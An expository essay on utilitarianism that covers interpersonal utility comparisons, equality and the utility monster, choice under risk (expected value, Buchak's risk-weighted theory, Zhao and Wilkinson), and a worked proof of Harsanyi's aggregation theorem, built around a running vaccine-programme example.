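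In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart, who wrote the half in favour, suggests that Kant's test becomes a kind of utilitarianism if we ask which principles a humane and benevolent person would like to see as universal laws. He admits that Kant would have resisted this appeal to feeling. He also rejects the resulting theory, because someone who supports a rule for the sake of human happiness has no good reason to follow it when breaking it would produce more happiness.

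### Animals, strangers and people not yet born

Bentham counted animals as well as human beings. In a footnote to the *Introduction* he remarks that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and concludes that the question is not whether animals can reason or talk but "Can they suffer?" He still thought it acceptable to eat them because, he argued, a butcher gives them a quicker death than nature would. This can be disputed, since it ignores any pleasure the animal would have had by living longer, but it is an argument about consequences, including the animal's pain.

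Sidgwick agreed that leaving out any sentient being's pleasure would be arbitrary. He conceded that comparing our pains with those of animals is even harder than comparing them with other people's, but pointed out that anyone who thinks animal pain matters at all has the same difficulty.

Distance makes no difference in itself. If the million people in the vaccine example lived on another continent, programme A would still be worth 900 units. Distance can matter indirectly, since it may be harder to deliver vaccines there or to find out whether they worked.

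Sidgwick applied the same reasoning to time, arguing that the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, though our effects on later people are usually less certain. In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, similarly wrote that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

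Even a modest discount rate has large effects over a long period. Suppose a ministry discounts well-being by 3 percent a year, and programme A would save its 900 people a century from now. Those 900 lives would count as much as about 47 lives today, so the ministry would rather save 48 people now. At the same rate, one death now would outweigh more than two million deaths five hundred years from now. A ministry may reasonably discount money at 3 percent, because it can invest the money and because later generations may be richer. It may also allow for the chance that no one will be alive to benefit, but none of these reasons makes a later person's pain matter less.

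Some choices also affect how many people will exist. Sidgwick held that a utilitarian should maximize the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. A population of 1,500 with 8 units each (12,000 in total) is then better than a population of 1,000 with 10 units each (10,000 in total), even though everyone in the smaller population is happier. He acknowledged that this would seem a little absurd to common sense, and attributed that to the false precision of the calculation. Later critics have objected to the conclusion itself, because the same reasoning implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, much happier one.

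### What we need to compare

To add up well-being across people, we have to compare their gains and losses. Suppose a policy raises Ann from 4 to 7 and lowers Ben from 9 to 7. Ann gains 3 and Ben loses 2, so the total rises by 1. If Ben's scale had a different zero, so that he fell from 109 to 107, he would still lose 2 and the total would still rise by 1. But if one of Ben's units were worth two of Ann's, he would lose the equivalent of 4 of hers, and the policy would do more harm than good.

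Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes between comparing levels of well-being and comparing differences in it. With a fixed population, a utilitarian needs to compare only differences. Someone who judges a society by how well its worst-off members live needs to compare levels to find out who those members are. If a choice changes the number of people, the utilitarian also needs a common zero, because each additional person adds their whole level of well-being to the total.

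### Robbins's objection

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins argued that science cannot compare one person's satisfaction with another's. We can observe that Ann prefers tea to coffee and Ben prefers coffee to tea, but we cannot observe whether Ann enjoys her tea more than Ben enjoys his coffee.

Robbins later illustrated the difficulty with a story about an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's system to a Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that this could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he did not see how science could prove him wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical assumption.

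Many economists accepted Robbins's view and judged only changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any real policy meets that condition. Programme A does not if it gives a sore arm to anyone who would never have caught the disease.

### Harsanyi's reply: imagining oneself in the other person's position

Harsanyi points out that we make these comparisons all the time. If I can't use my ticket to a Mozart concert, I ask which of my friends would enjoy it most. If we all had the same tastes, I could answer by asking how much I would enjoy it in each friend's circumstances. But tastes differ, presumably for reasons such as genes, upbringing and experience, so I have to judge how much I would enjoy it if I had each friend's psychology too.

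Harsanyi writes this as U = V(A, R), where A is the person's position, R lists the personal characteristics that shape their tastes, and V stands for psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know these laws only roughly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but our judgments are still meaningful.

He accepts that we may be unable to make some comparisons. If a group of people claim to get great enjoyment from very esoteric abstract art, an outsider may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks that few moral or political decisions depend on cases like this.

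I don't think this fully answers Robbins. Suppose we multiply by ten the well-being of everyone with the Brahmin's ancestry and upbringing. The new version of V predicts exactly the same choices as the old one, including choices between gambles, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which version is right. But the Brahmin's nervous system works much like anyone else's, and we have no reason to think that caste makes feelings ten times stronger. Here we are reasoning from similar causes to similar effects, which is also how we know that other people feel pain at all. This reasoning supports rough comparisons, though it is weaker evidence about how strong a feeling is than about whether it exists.

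### Ng's reply: the smallest noticeable increment

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a common unit. He assumed, as a first principle that nobody could prove, that these increases are equal for everyone. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, tries to derive that equality from a more basic principle.

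Ng starts from the fact that our senses are limited. Someone who likes two spoons of sugar in coffee may not be able to tell 2 from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9, but still prefer 2 to 1.9. He then proposes that one option is better for society than another if at least half the population prefers it and nobody in the other half notices enough difference to prefer the alternative.

Suppose there are four people. A change makes the first two better off by just less than they can notice, and the other two worse off by just less than they can notice. By Ng's principle, any larger gain to the first two would have been an improvement, and any larger loss to the others would have made things worse, so at the boundary social welfare stays the same. A second change of the same size benefits the first and third people and harms the second and fourth. Social welfare again stays the same. Overall, the first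 person has gained two steps, the fourth has lost two, and the others are back where they started. Ng concludes that we can move equal numbers of steps between any two people without changing social welfare, so social welfare is the unweighted sum.

The derivation doesn't show by observation that one person's step feels as large as another's. Ng's principle is a moral claim, and an egalitarian would reject it if the half who gain are rich and the half who lose are miserable. The principle also gives more weight to people with finer discrimination. If Ann can notice 200 steps between her worst and best days and Ben only 100, Ann's range counts twice as much as his, even if Ben's worst days are just as awful.

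Ng's more persuasive point is that almost everybody would agree that falling into boiling water would harm you far more than an ant bite would harm me. Difficult cases don't make that comparison meaningless. I think that Robbins was right that such comparisons go beyond what we can observe directly, but that the economists who gave them up altogether went too far.

### When the sum favours equality

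Bentham argued that a richer person is happier than a poorer one, but not in proportion to the difference in wealth. Suppose a person's well-being equals the square root of their income. Two people with incomes of 100 and 4 then have 10 + 2 = 12 units of well-being between them. Moving 21 units of income from the richer to the poorer gives them incomes of 79 and 25 and raises the total to about 8.9 + 5 = 13.9. Equal incomes of 52 give the greatest total, about 14.4.

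The total rises because an extra unit of income is worth about five times as much to the poorer person at the start. Redistribution can be worthwhile even if it wastes a good deal of income. If taxes discouraged work so much that the pair's total income fell from 104 to 72, equal shares of 36 would give them 6 + 6 = 12, the same total as before redistribution.

Bentham thought that when the state takes away someone's wealth, that person feels the disappointment as a separate pain, other owners become afraid, and that fear weakens the motive to work. He therefore put security of property ahead of equality as an aim of government.

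The utilitarian case for equality of income rests on its effects. Equality of well-being has an even smaller role. Sidgwick suggested using it to choose between options whose totals seem equal, which he expected to happen fairly often because our estimates are rough. He would prefer giving two people 50 units each to giving one 90 and the other 10, but he would choose a slightly larger total however unequally it was divided.

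### Sen's objection

In the square-root example, both people get the same well-being from the same income. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, asked in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) what happens if one person has a disability and gets only half as much well-being as the other from any income. The table shows three ways of dividing the 104 units.

| Division | Income of first person | Income of disabled person | Well-being of first | Well-being of disabled person | Total |
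|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 83.2 | 20.8 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| Equal incomes | 52 | 52 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Equal well-being | 20.8 | 83.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

With equal incomes, the disabled person already has half as much well-being as the other. The utilitarian division gives the disabled person a fifth of the income and a quarter as much well-being as the other. Sen thought justice requires at least that we not give less income to someone who is worse off than another person at every level of income.

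Edgeworth had accepted this kind of result long before. He believed that some classes of people have a greater capacity for pleasure, and concluded that they should have more means and more pleasure. Guidi quotes his revision of the maxim, in which "every just perceivable increment of pleasure" counts for one. Edgeworth even thought that a greater capacity for happiness might entitle a person to extra votes.

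One utilitarian reply is that many disabilities impose a cost, such as paying for a wheelchair or a carer, rather than reducing the value of every unit of income. Suppose the cost is 40 units, total income is 104 units, and each person's well-being is the square root of the income left after any such cost. The best division then gives 72 units to the disabled person and 32 to the other. In cases like this, maximizing total well-being gives more income to the person with the greater need.

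Another reply is that we seldom know who gets more out of income. Bentham assumed equal capacities because he saw no way to measure the differences, and the economist Abba Lerner later turned this ignorance into an argument for equal division. Suppose we know that one of the two people gets half as much out of the same income as the other, but we don't know which. On average, each of them then gets three quarters of the square root of their income, and the best division is 52 each. Guidi also reports that the economist A. C. Pigou answered in 1912 that differences in capacity often come from education and surroundings, which society can improve.

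None of this helps when we know that a person's condition reduces the benefit of everything we could give them, as depression may sometimes do. A utilitarian can say that the income does more good elsewhere, and that it would be strange to spend it where it does less. Sen's reader will probably still feel that the person has lost out twice, once through the condition and again by receiving less income.

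### Nozick's utility monster

Nozick took the same objection to an extreme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a "utility monster", a being who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If the monster gets a hundred times as much well-being from any income as an ordinary person does, the best division of the 104 units leaves the ordinary person with about a hundredth of one unit. Universality doesn't protect the ordinary person, because the monster's happiness is given no extra weight.

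The usual reply is that we can't really imagine such a creature. We picture a greedy man, for whom the tenth dinner is worth much less than the first, and our disapproval of him is weak evidence about a being whose joy really is that great. Another reply reverses the case. If the monster's suffering were a hundred times worse than any human pain, many of us would agree to bear some headaches to relieve it. But the monster would then also be the worst off, so people who give priority to the worst off would agree as well. The original case remains a real problem for the theory, though we are unlikely ever to face it.

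### The separateness of persons

John Rawls objected to the adding itself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It is sensible for one person to accept a pain now to avoid a greater one later. He argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as if its members were parts of a single person.

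The patient's treatment illustrates what Rawls had in mind. The patient suffers 20 units of pain and nausea to escape an ache worth 30, for a net gain of 10. Suppose instead that Ann has the pain and nausea and Ben escapes the ache. The sum is still +10, but Ann is 20 units worse off.

A utilitarian can agree that Ann gets nothing in return and claim only that 30 units of suffering are worse than 20. If we spare Ann, Ben has to bear the larger amount, also without compensation. Sidgwick also questioned whether the boundary between persons matters that much. If an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of somebody else, he can also ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one in the future. Hume had held that there is no permanent self, only a series of feelings. Sidgwick saw no obvious reason why, if Hume was right, one part of the series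 should care more about another part than about anyone else's feelings. This argument helps the utilitarian less than it seems to, since it could equally well lead someone to care only about the present.

Rawls's critics sometimes reply that treating people as equals means adding. The philosopher Derek Parfit used this argument to defend saving the larger of two groups, writing, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He was replying to John Taurek, who had argued in 1977 that we need not save the many rather than the few.

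Muñoz shows why Parfit's inference fails by comparing the two views to voting rules. Majority rule treats voters equally because it ignores who holds which preference. A unanimity rule, which Taurek's view resembles, also treats them equally because every voter has the same veto. Under majority rule, one more supporter breaks a tie, but equality alone does not require this. If a ministry could save either 900 people or a different 100, most of us would want it to save the 900. But the utilitarian needs summing as a separate premise, for which Harsanyi offered formal arguments.

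### Friends and family

Universality seems to leave no room for caring more about your own child than about a stranger's. The radical philosopher William Godwin readily accepted this in 1793. He thought that if a palace is on fire and you can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books will benefit thousands, or his chambermaid, you should save the archbishop, even if the maid is your mother.

Sidgwick thought that partiality usually serves the general happiness. Affection is among the greatest pleasures, and we know the needs of our friends and children much better than those of strangers. Children suffer if they can't rely on their parents. Most people can love only a few others strongly, and if we suppressed these attachments, their feeling for humanity in general would be, in a phrase he took from Aristotle, "but a watery kindness".

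Bernard Williams, Smart's co-author, later objected that this is the wrong kind of reason. If a man can save either his wife or a stranger, and stops to consider whether morality permits him to choose his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Sidgwick had already answered this in part by arguing that the general happiness is the standard by which we judge conduct but need not be the motive on which people act. If the world goes better when husbands rescue their wives without thinking, a utilitarian should want husbands to have that disposition.

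This still makes the husband's loyalty depend on its effects, and sometimes disloyalty would do more good. As Muñoz notes, even Parfit did not think that you must save two strangers rather than your own child. A utilitarian could say that a parent who saves their child does wrong but shouldn't be blamed, because parents whose love gave way whenever they could save more people would do less good over their lifetimes. I find that plausible for rescues, which are rare.

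This argument is less convincing for ordinary spending. Sidgwick also argued that few people have the power or knowledge to help many others. That may have been true in 1874, but today anyone with a bank account can pay for a stranger's vaccination on another continent. If an extra unit of income is worth five times as much to a family with an income of 4 as to a family with an income of 100, a utilitarian in the richer family should give away far more than custom expects, until giving more would do more harm at home than good abroad.

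## Choosing when the probabilities are known

Bentham listed certainty among the things that give a pleasure or pain its value, but he gave no rule for how much an uncertain one should count. Sidgwick supplied one, observing that people already put numbers on chances, so when we know the chance exactly, we can say exactly how much value the doubt removes. A 60 percent chance of a pleasure is worth 60 percent of the pleasure. A patient might accept a treatment that causes 20 units of pain and nausea to escape an ache of 30 units that would otherwise be certain. If the ache had only a 60 percent chance of coming, it would count for 18 units, and the treatment would no longer be worth having.

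The general rule is the expected value formula. Suppose an option has possible outcomes with values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Then:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

In the vaccine example, this gives 900 for programme A and 920 for programme B. A utilitarian who goes by expected value therefore chooses B and accepts an 8 percent chance that all 1,000 people die, including the 900 whom A would have saved.

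### What would be best and what it is best to choose

Telling the minister to pick whichever programme will in fact save more people is not enough, as an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure John and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

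The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe drug A, although she is certain that it is not the best drug for John. The margin would be far wider with realistic numbers, since dying is much worse than curing a rash is good.

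Relative to the facts, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, but relative to her evidence, she ought to prescribe drug A. If she has misread her evidence, what she ought to do relative to her beliefs may be different from both. Utilitarians disagree about which of these acts should be called "right".

The case for judging acts by the facts, rather than by the agent's evidence, is that a consequentialist ultimately cares about results. *Consequentialism* (2020) describes the best actual outcome as the goal and choosing the best expected outcome as the means to it. Suppose a pharmacist knows which drug is the cure, and Jill asks the pharmacist which one she ought to prescribe. She already knows what her own evidence supports, so she must be asking about the facts.

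The drawback of this view is that a minister who carefully chooses programme B acts wrongly if the programme happens to fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, some utilitarians accept verdicts like this and add that nobody should blame the person who acted. Others judge acts by the consequences that people could reasonably expect.

The argument for judging acts by the evidence is that morality should give people advice they can use, and Jill can't follow the advice to prescribe the cure without knowing which drug it is. According to a PhilPapers summary, the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objects that the fact-based standard violates the principle that "ought" implies "can", because in most situations we cannot produce the best available consequences. Jill could hand John the right drug, but only in the sense that someone could open a stranger's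 safe by guessing the combination.

Utilitarianism is still hard to apply when it goes by the evidence. Fred Feldman argues that switching to expected utility doesn't make the theory any more practical. Jackson's example has three drugs and a few simple numbers, but a real doctor would struggle to list the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. One answer is that a standard of rightness need not be a method of deciding, just as golfers don't calculate forces before a shot even though the laws of physics govern the ball's flight.

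Some philosophers accept both senses of "ought", and the disagreement is partly about a word. But the minister has to choose before anyone knows whether programme B will work, so she needs a rule for choosing on the evidence. Jackson's example rules out picking the option most likely to be best, since that would mean risking John's life. It doesn't show that the rule should be maximising expected value, because maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best, also favours drug A. The two rules give different answers in the vaccine example, where maximin selects programme A.

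### Caution within expected utility theory

Most decision theorists think that a rational person maximizes expected utility. This need not mean maximizing expected total well-being, because "utility" here is a number that represents how someone ranks gambles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a utilitarian could let utility be any increasing function of total well-being. An outcome with twice the well-being would then have more utility, but not necessarily twice as much.

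Suppose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. Programme A has a utility of √900 = 30, and B has an expected utility of 0.92 × √1,000, or about 29.1, so A is better. Choosing A doesn't require extreme caution, since A is also better if utility is the number of lives saved raised to any positive power below about 0.79.

When a curve like this applies to money, it often reflects the fact that a rich person gets less from another pound than a poor person does. That can't explain a curve for lives saved, because the thousandth person saved would have lost as much by dying as the first. The curve therefore has to represent an attitude to risk, which is not part of any of the four moral claims of classical utilitarianism. Someone can accept hedonism, universality, summing and consequentialism and still prefer programme A.

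But the utilitarian values everyone's total well-being, not the number of people a programme saves, so the square root should be taken of that total. If each of the million people counts for one unit, A leaves a total of 999,900, while B leaves either 1,000,000 or 999,000. The expected square roots are about 999.950 for A and 999.960 for B, so B is still favoured, because the curve is almost straight over such a small part of its range. To favour A, a cautious utilitarian would need a much sharper curve, or would have to apply the square root only to this programme's results, which are not the total that the theory values.

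### Buchak's theory

Lara Buchak represents caution differently in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the motive with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk having no coffee. Expected utility theory represents both drinkers with the same utility curve, although only the one who can't tolerate a second cup gets less out of it.

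Buchak keeps the value of the outcomes separate from the attitude to risk. Her method starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With the utilities in order from worst (u₁) to best (uₙ), the formula is:

risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain get less weight than their probability.

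Suppose a programme saves nobody with probability 0.2, 600 people with probability 0.3 and 1,000 with probability 0.5. The chance of saving at least 600 is 0.8, so the first 600 lives count for 0.8² × 600 = 384. The chance of saving the other 400 is 0.5, so they add 0.5² × 400 = 100. The programme is therefore worth 484, while its expected value is 680.

On this weighting, Programme B is worth 0.92² × 1,000 = 846.4 and A is still worth 900, so A ranks higher. The squared probability, 0.8464, is the chance that two independent attempts at B would both succeed, so B is valued at the number the government would save on average if it made two attempts and had to keep the worse result. Any power of p above about 1.26 also favours A. Counting the rest of the million people makes no difference this time, as long as their well-being is certain, because it adds the same amount to both programmes.

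This way of choosing also gives people a reason to spread their efforts. Two independent programmes, each with a 0.92 chance of saving 500 people, have the same expected value as B (920), but with the squared weighting they are worth 851.8, slightly more than B. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak argues that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide donations among several charities. Snowden (2015) replies in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences…* that risk aversion is unjustified when the giver's preferences are altruistic, so someone who gives only once should choose a single charity.

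### The sure-thing principle

Buchak's theory conflicts with the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. Suppose you have no influence on whether some event happens. Under this principle, if you ought to choose an option supposing that the event happens, and also supposing that it doesn't, then you ought to choose that option. It follows that when two options have the same result if the event happens, you can ignore that possibility when comparing them.

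Suppose the disease in the vaccine example has a 90 percent chance of dying out by itself, in which case everybody lives whichever programme the minister has ordered. The example is otherwise unchanged. With programme A, at least 900 of the 1,000 people at risk survive, and all 1,000 survive with probability 0.9, so the squared weighting gives 900 + 0.81 × 100 = 981. With programme B, all 1,000 survive with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.992, which gives 0.992² × 1,000, or about 984. The minister should now order B, but should prefer A if news arrives that the disease has not died out.

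If a minister knows that free and relevant news would lead her to switch, she would rather order programme B today than wait for the news. Critics of theories like Buchak's object both to this kind of inconsistency over time and to turning down free information.

The best-known evidence on the other side is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will be drawn. In the first choice, one option pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89, $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Most people take the certain million. In the second choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing under either option. One option pays $1 million on tickets 90 to 100, and the other pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Most people now take the chance of $5 million. Yet the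 two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options.

People who choose this way violate the sure-thing principle, and they often feel no need to apologize for it. They can say that they value a guarantee, and that they have to look at a whole gamble to see whether it offers one. Buchak, replying to two critics, maintains that people who follow her theory are rational, but concedes that the criticisms reveal some of its drawbacks. These seem serious to me when the choices are about other people's lives. Whether the disease might have died out is irrelevant to the people dying of it, and I find it hard to see why it should affect which programme they get.

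Even so, the sure-thing principle alone does not establish risk neutrality, the view that prospects should be ranked by expected value alone. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of lives saved obeys the principle and still chooses programme A.

### Averaging over many choices

The most familiar argument for maximizing expected value is that it gives better results in the long run. If many governments face independent choices like the vaccine example, those that choose B will save about 920 people per choice on average, and those that choose A will save 900.

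B reliably saves more people than A only over a long run of choices. Over 100 such choices, B still has about an 18 percent chance of saving fewer people in total than A. It takes about a thousand choices to bring that chance down to 1 percent, which is more epidemics than any minister will face.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, add that failures may be correlated. They describe a drug with a 1 percent chance of working on a new disease strain. If it fails, it fails for everyone, so people could choose it repeatedly without saving a single life. Programme B has the same problem if its 8 percent chance of failure comes from an unknown fact about the vaccine. Using it in 100 countries would then give a 92 percent chance of saving everyone and an 8 percent chance of saving no one.

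They offer another argument that doesn't depend on repetition. Suppose you would rather flip a coin to save five people than save one for certain, and would rather flip a coin to save fifteen than save five for certain. Then, they argue, you should prefer a 25 percent chance of saving fifteen to saving one for certain, because this is the first gamble with its prize replaced by the second gamble. By adding more steps, they reach gambles that will probably save nobody. The argument works against people who like modest gambles and dislike long shots. But the cautious choosers described above would not take the second gamble, because both the square root and the squared weighting favour saving five people for certain over a coin flip for fifteen.

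### Zhao's argument for ignoring risk

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao tries to repair the long-run argument. The main example resembles the choice between A and B. A disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50 percent chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other will certainly save 400. Zhao thinks many of us would choose the safe response and that doing so seems permissible.

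Zhao sees two gaps in the simple argument. It doesn't explain why a one-time choice should depend on what would happen if someone made it many times. Repetition also never quite removes the risk. After 100 rounds, the risky response still has a 2.8 percent chance of doing no better than the safe one, and a risk-averse person gives extra weight to such possibilities.

The repaired argument has two steps, the first of which concerns preferences over long series of choices. As independent gambles accumulate, the expected gain grows in proportion to their number, but the typical spread grows only with its square root. Anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse will therefore eventually prefer the series with the higher expected value. In the vaccine example, someone who maximizes the expected square root of total lives saved prefers A in a single choice, but prefers B as soon as there are two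 (about 42.5 for B against 42.4 for A). With the squared weighting, the switch takes about sixty choices. The choices need not be identical, so Zhao can treat an epidemic as one of the many risky decisions in a person's life.

The second step connects the series to the single choice. Zhao defends resolute choice, the principle that a person should adopt the best long-term plan and stick to it. Otherwise the minister might choose the safe option every time and end up with a series of choices that she herself thinks worse than the alternative. Zhao argues similarly that each person should follow the rule that it would be best for everyone to follow.

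Zhao concedes that resolute choice leaves exceptions. Someone near the end of life may have too few decisions left for the argument to work, and one enormous decision may outweigh all the others. This is awkward for a utilitarian because it implies that a young minister should order B while an old one, with the same evidence and the same people at risk, may order A. Appealing to a rule for everyone avoids this problem but faces Smart's objection to following a rule when breaking it would do more good.

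Wilkinson thinks, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, that the exceptions matter more than Zhao allows. However many other decisions a person faces, there is some choice with stakes high enough for caution to prevail. Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to research new breeds of wheat. A theory that gives different advice only in cases like these therefore still differs on the decisions that matter most.

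The series may also have to be very long. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. With the square root, the gamble is better only after more than 2,540 repetitions. With the squared weighting, Wilkinson gives a figure of only 11, but this appears to be a slip. On that weighting, 11 gambles are worth about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the safe option. The gamble needs more than 300,000 repetitions to match the safe option, which strengthens Wilkinson's case.

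Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues for expected value from evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option partly by what choosing it would be evidence for. If the minister chooses B, that is some evidence that many similar people facing similar decisions elsewhere also choose the riskier option. In effect she is choosing for all of them, so the average result is likely to be close to the expected value, as it would be over a long run of gambles. But evidential decision theory is controversial, and the argument will not persuade a minister who cares only about what her choice causes.

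### Risks that are already there

Classical utilitarians have a simpler reason to be nearly risk-neutral. The total they care about includes everyone, and wars, harvests and other diseases already make it uncertain. Suppose that deaths from all other causes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000 and are independent of the vaccine. If we apply the squared weighting to the total, B is better than A by the equivalent of about ten lives. The two programmes are equally good when the standard deviation is about 1,000, which is far less than the uncertainty about deaths worldwide.

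A consequentialist who cares about how well things go overall has little reason to choose A to avoid the risk that the programme achieves nothing, because that is a concern about the minister's own contribution. I think this is the best argument for choosing B on grounds of total lives, and it works even for one minister facing one epidemic.

It fails when the stakes are much larger than the existing uncertainty. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers such a case. He accepts for the sake of argument that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of human pleasure minus pain. He argues that this sets the goal of moral action, but not how to choose the means to it when the results are uncertain.

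In Pettigrew's model, a billion-year future of great happiness has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and an equally long future of equally great misery has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Under expected value, the happy future gets a hundred times the weight of the miserable one. But if r(p) is p to the power of 1.5, the miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one. Pettigrew calculates that a person with this moderate aversion to risk should prefer a charity that works for a painless end to humanity over one that works to prevent extinction.

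Many people will conclude from this that one of the assumptions is false, and Pettigrew doesn't say which one to give up. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd might reject the weighting, the total view or the invented probabilities. The example doesn't show that risk neutrality is safe when probabilities are very small, because expected value has its own problems there.

Pettigrew also discusses whose attitude to risk should count. If the chooser's own attitude counts, two ministers who agree about all the facts and the value of every outcome may have opposite duties. Pettigrew suggests using the attitudes of the people affected instead, and giving extra weight to the cautious ones. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight towards a summit who must decide for everyone whether to go on. Five would accept the risk of serious injury and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks she should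 turn back.

In the vaccine example, though, caution about the total favors A, while concern for each person's prospects favors B. Anyone who would otherwise die of the disease has a 90 percent chance of surviving under A and a 92 percent chance under B. Harsanyi based an argument for maximizing the sum on individual chances like these.

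## Harsanyi's two arguments for maximizing the sum

Bentham told legislators to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person and take the balance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify adding, and little more in Mill. Without a justification, the utilitarian has no answer to the minister who cares about equality.

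Harsanyi tried to fill the gap with two arguments, in papers from 1953 and 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace both to the idea of building a standard of social welfare out of the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. To see how that theory assigns utilities, suppose Ann's best outcome has a utility of 1 and her worst has a utility of 0. If a middling outcome is exactly as good for her as a 60 percent chance of the best and a 40 percent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.6.

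### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument is a theorem with three conditions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state them in terms of what is good for people, where Harsanyi had spoken of what people prefer:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys it too.
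3. Ex ante Pareto holds. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

If all three conditions are true, we can choose a utility scale for each person so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when its expected sum of utilities is higher, even though none of the conditions involves adding utilities.

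The proof is short for two people, Ann and Ben. We put each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and write W(a, b) for the overall utility of an outcome in which Ann has utility a and Ben has utility b. Overall utility depends only on a and b because of ex ante Pareto. If two outcomes give Ann the same utility and Ben the same utility, they are equally good for both people and therefore equally good overall, whatever else differs. We can also set W(0, 0) = 0.

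Now compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann a and Ben b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the split toss, heads gives Ann a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Ben b. Either way, Ann has a half chance of a and Ben has a half chance of b. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Because the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory, we can write this as:

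½W(a, b) + ½ × 0 = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

It follows that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b), so Ann's part and Ben's part simply add.

One step is left. Because of how we built Ann's scale, having a for certain is exactly as good for her as a chance a of 1 and otherwise 0. Ben gets 0 in both cases, so the two are also equally good overall, and W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben. If we write α for W(1, 0) and β for W(0, 1), the result is:

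W(a, b) = αa + βb

Both weights are positive, because giving one person their best outcome is an improvement when the other is unaffected. The same steps work for a million people.

So the adding comes from the arithmetic of probability, and ex ante Pareto extends it from gambles to outcomes that are certain. The proof also assumes that we can combine people's outcomes freely, so that there is, for example, an outcome in which Ann has a and Ben has 0. Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that mathematicians can prove the result without it, but the proof becomes much less intuitive and the weights may no longer be unique.

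### What equal weights need

The three conditions put no limit on α and β except that they are positive. A planner who gives Ann a thousand times Ben's weight satisfies all of them. To get equal weights, we have to add universality, and for that we have to be able to compare people's levels of well-being. Suppose it makes no difference whether Ann is at level 7 and Ben at level 3, or the other way round. If U stands for each person's utility with the weight already included, then:

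U_Ann(7) + U_Ben(3) = U_Ann(3) + U_Ben(7)

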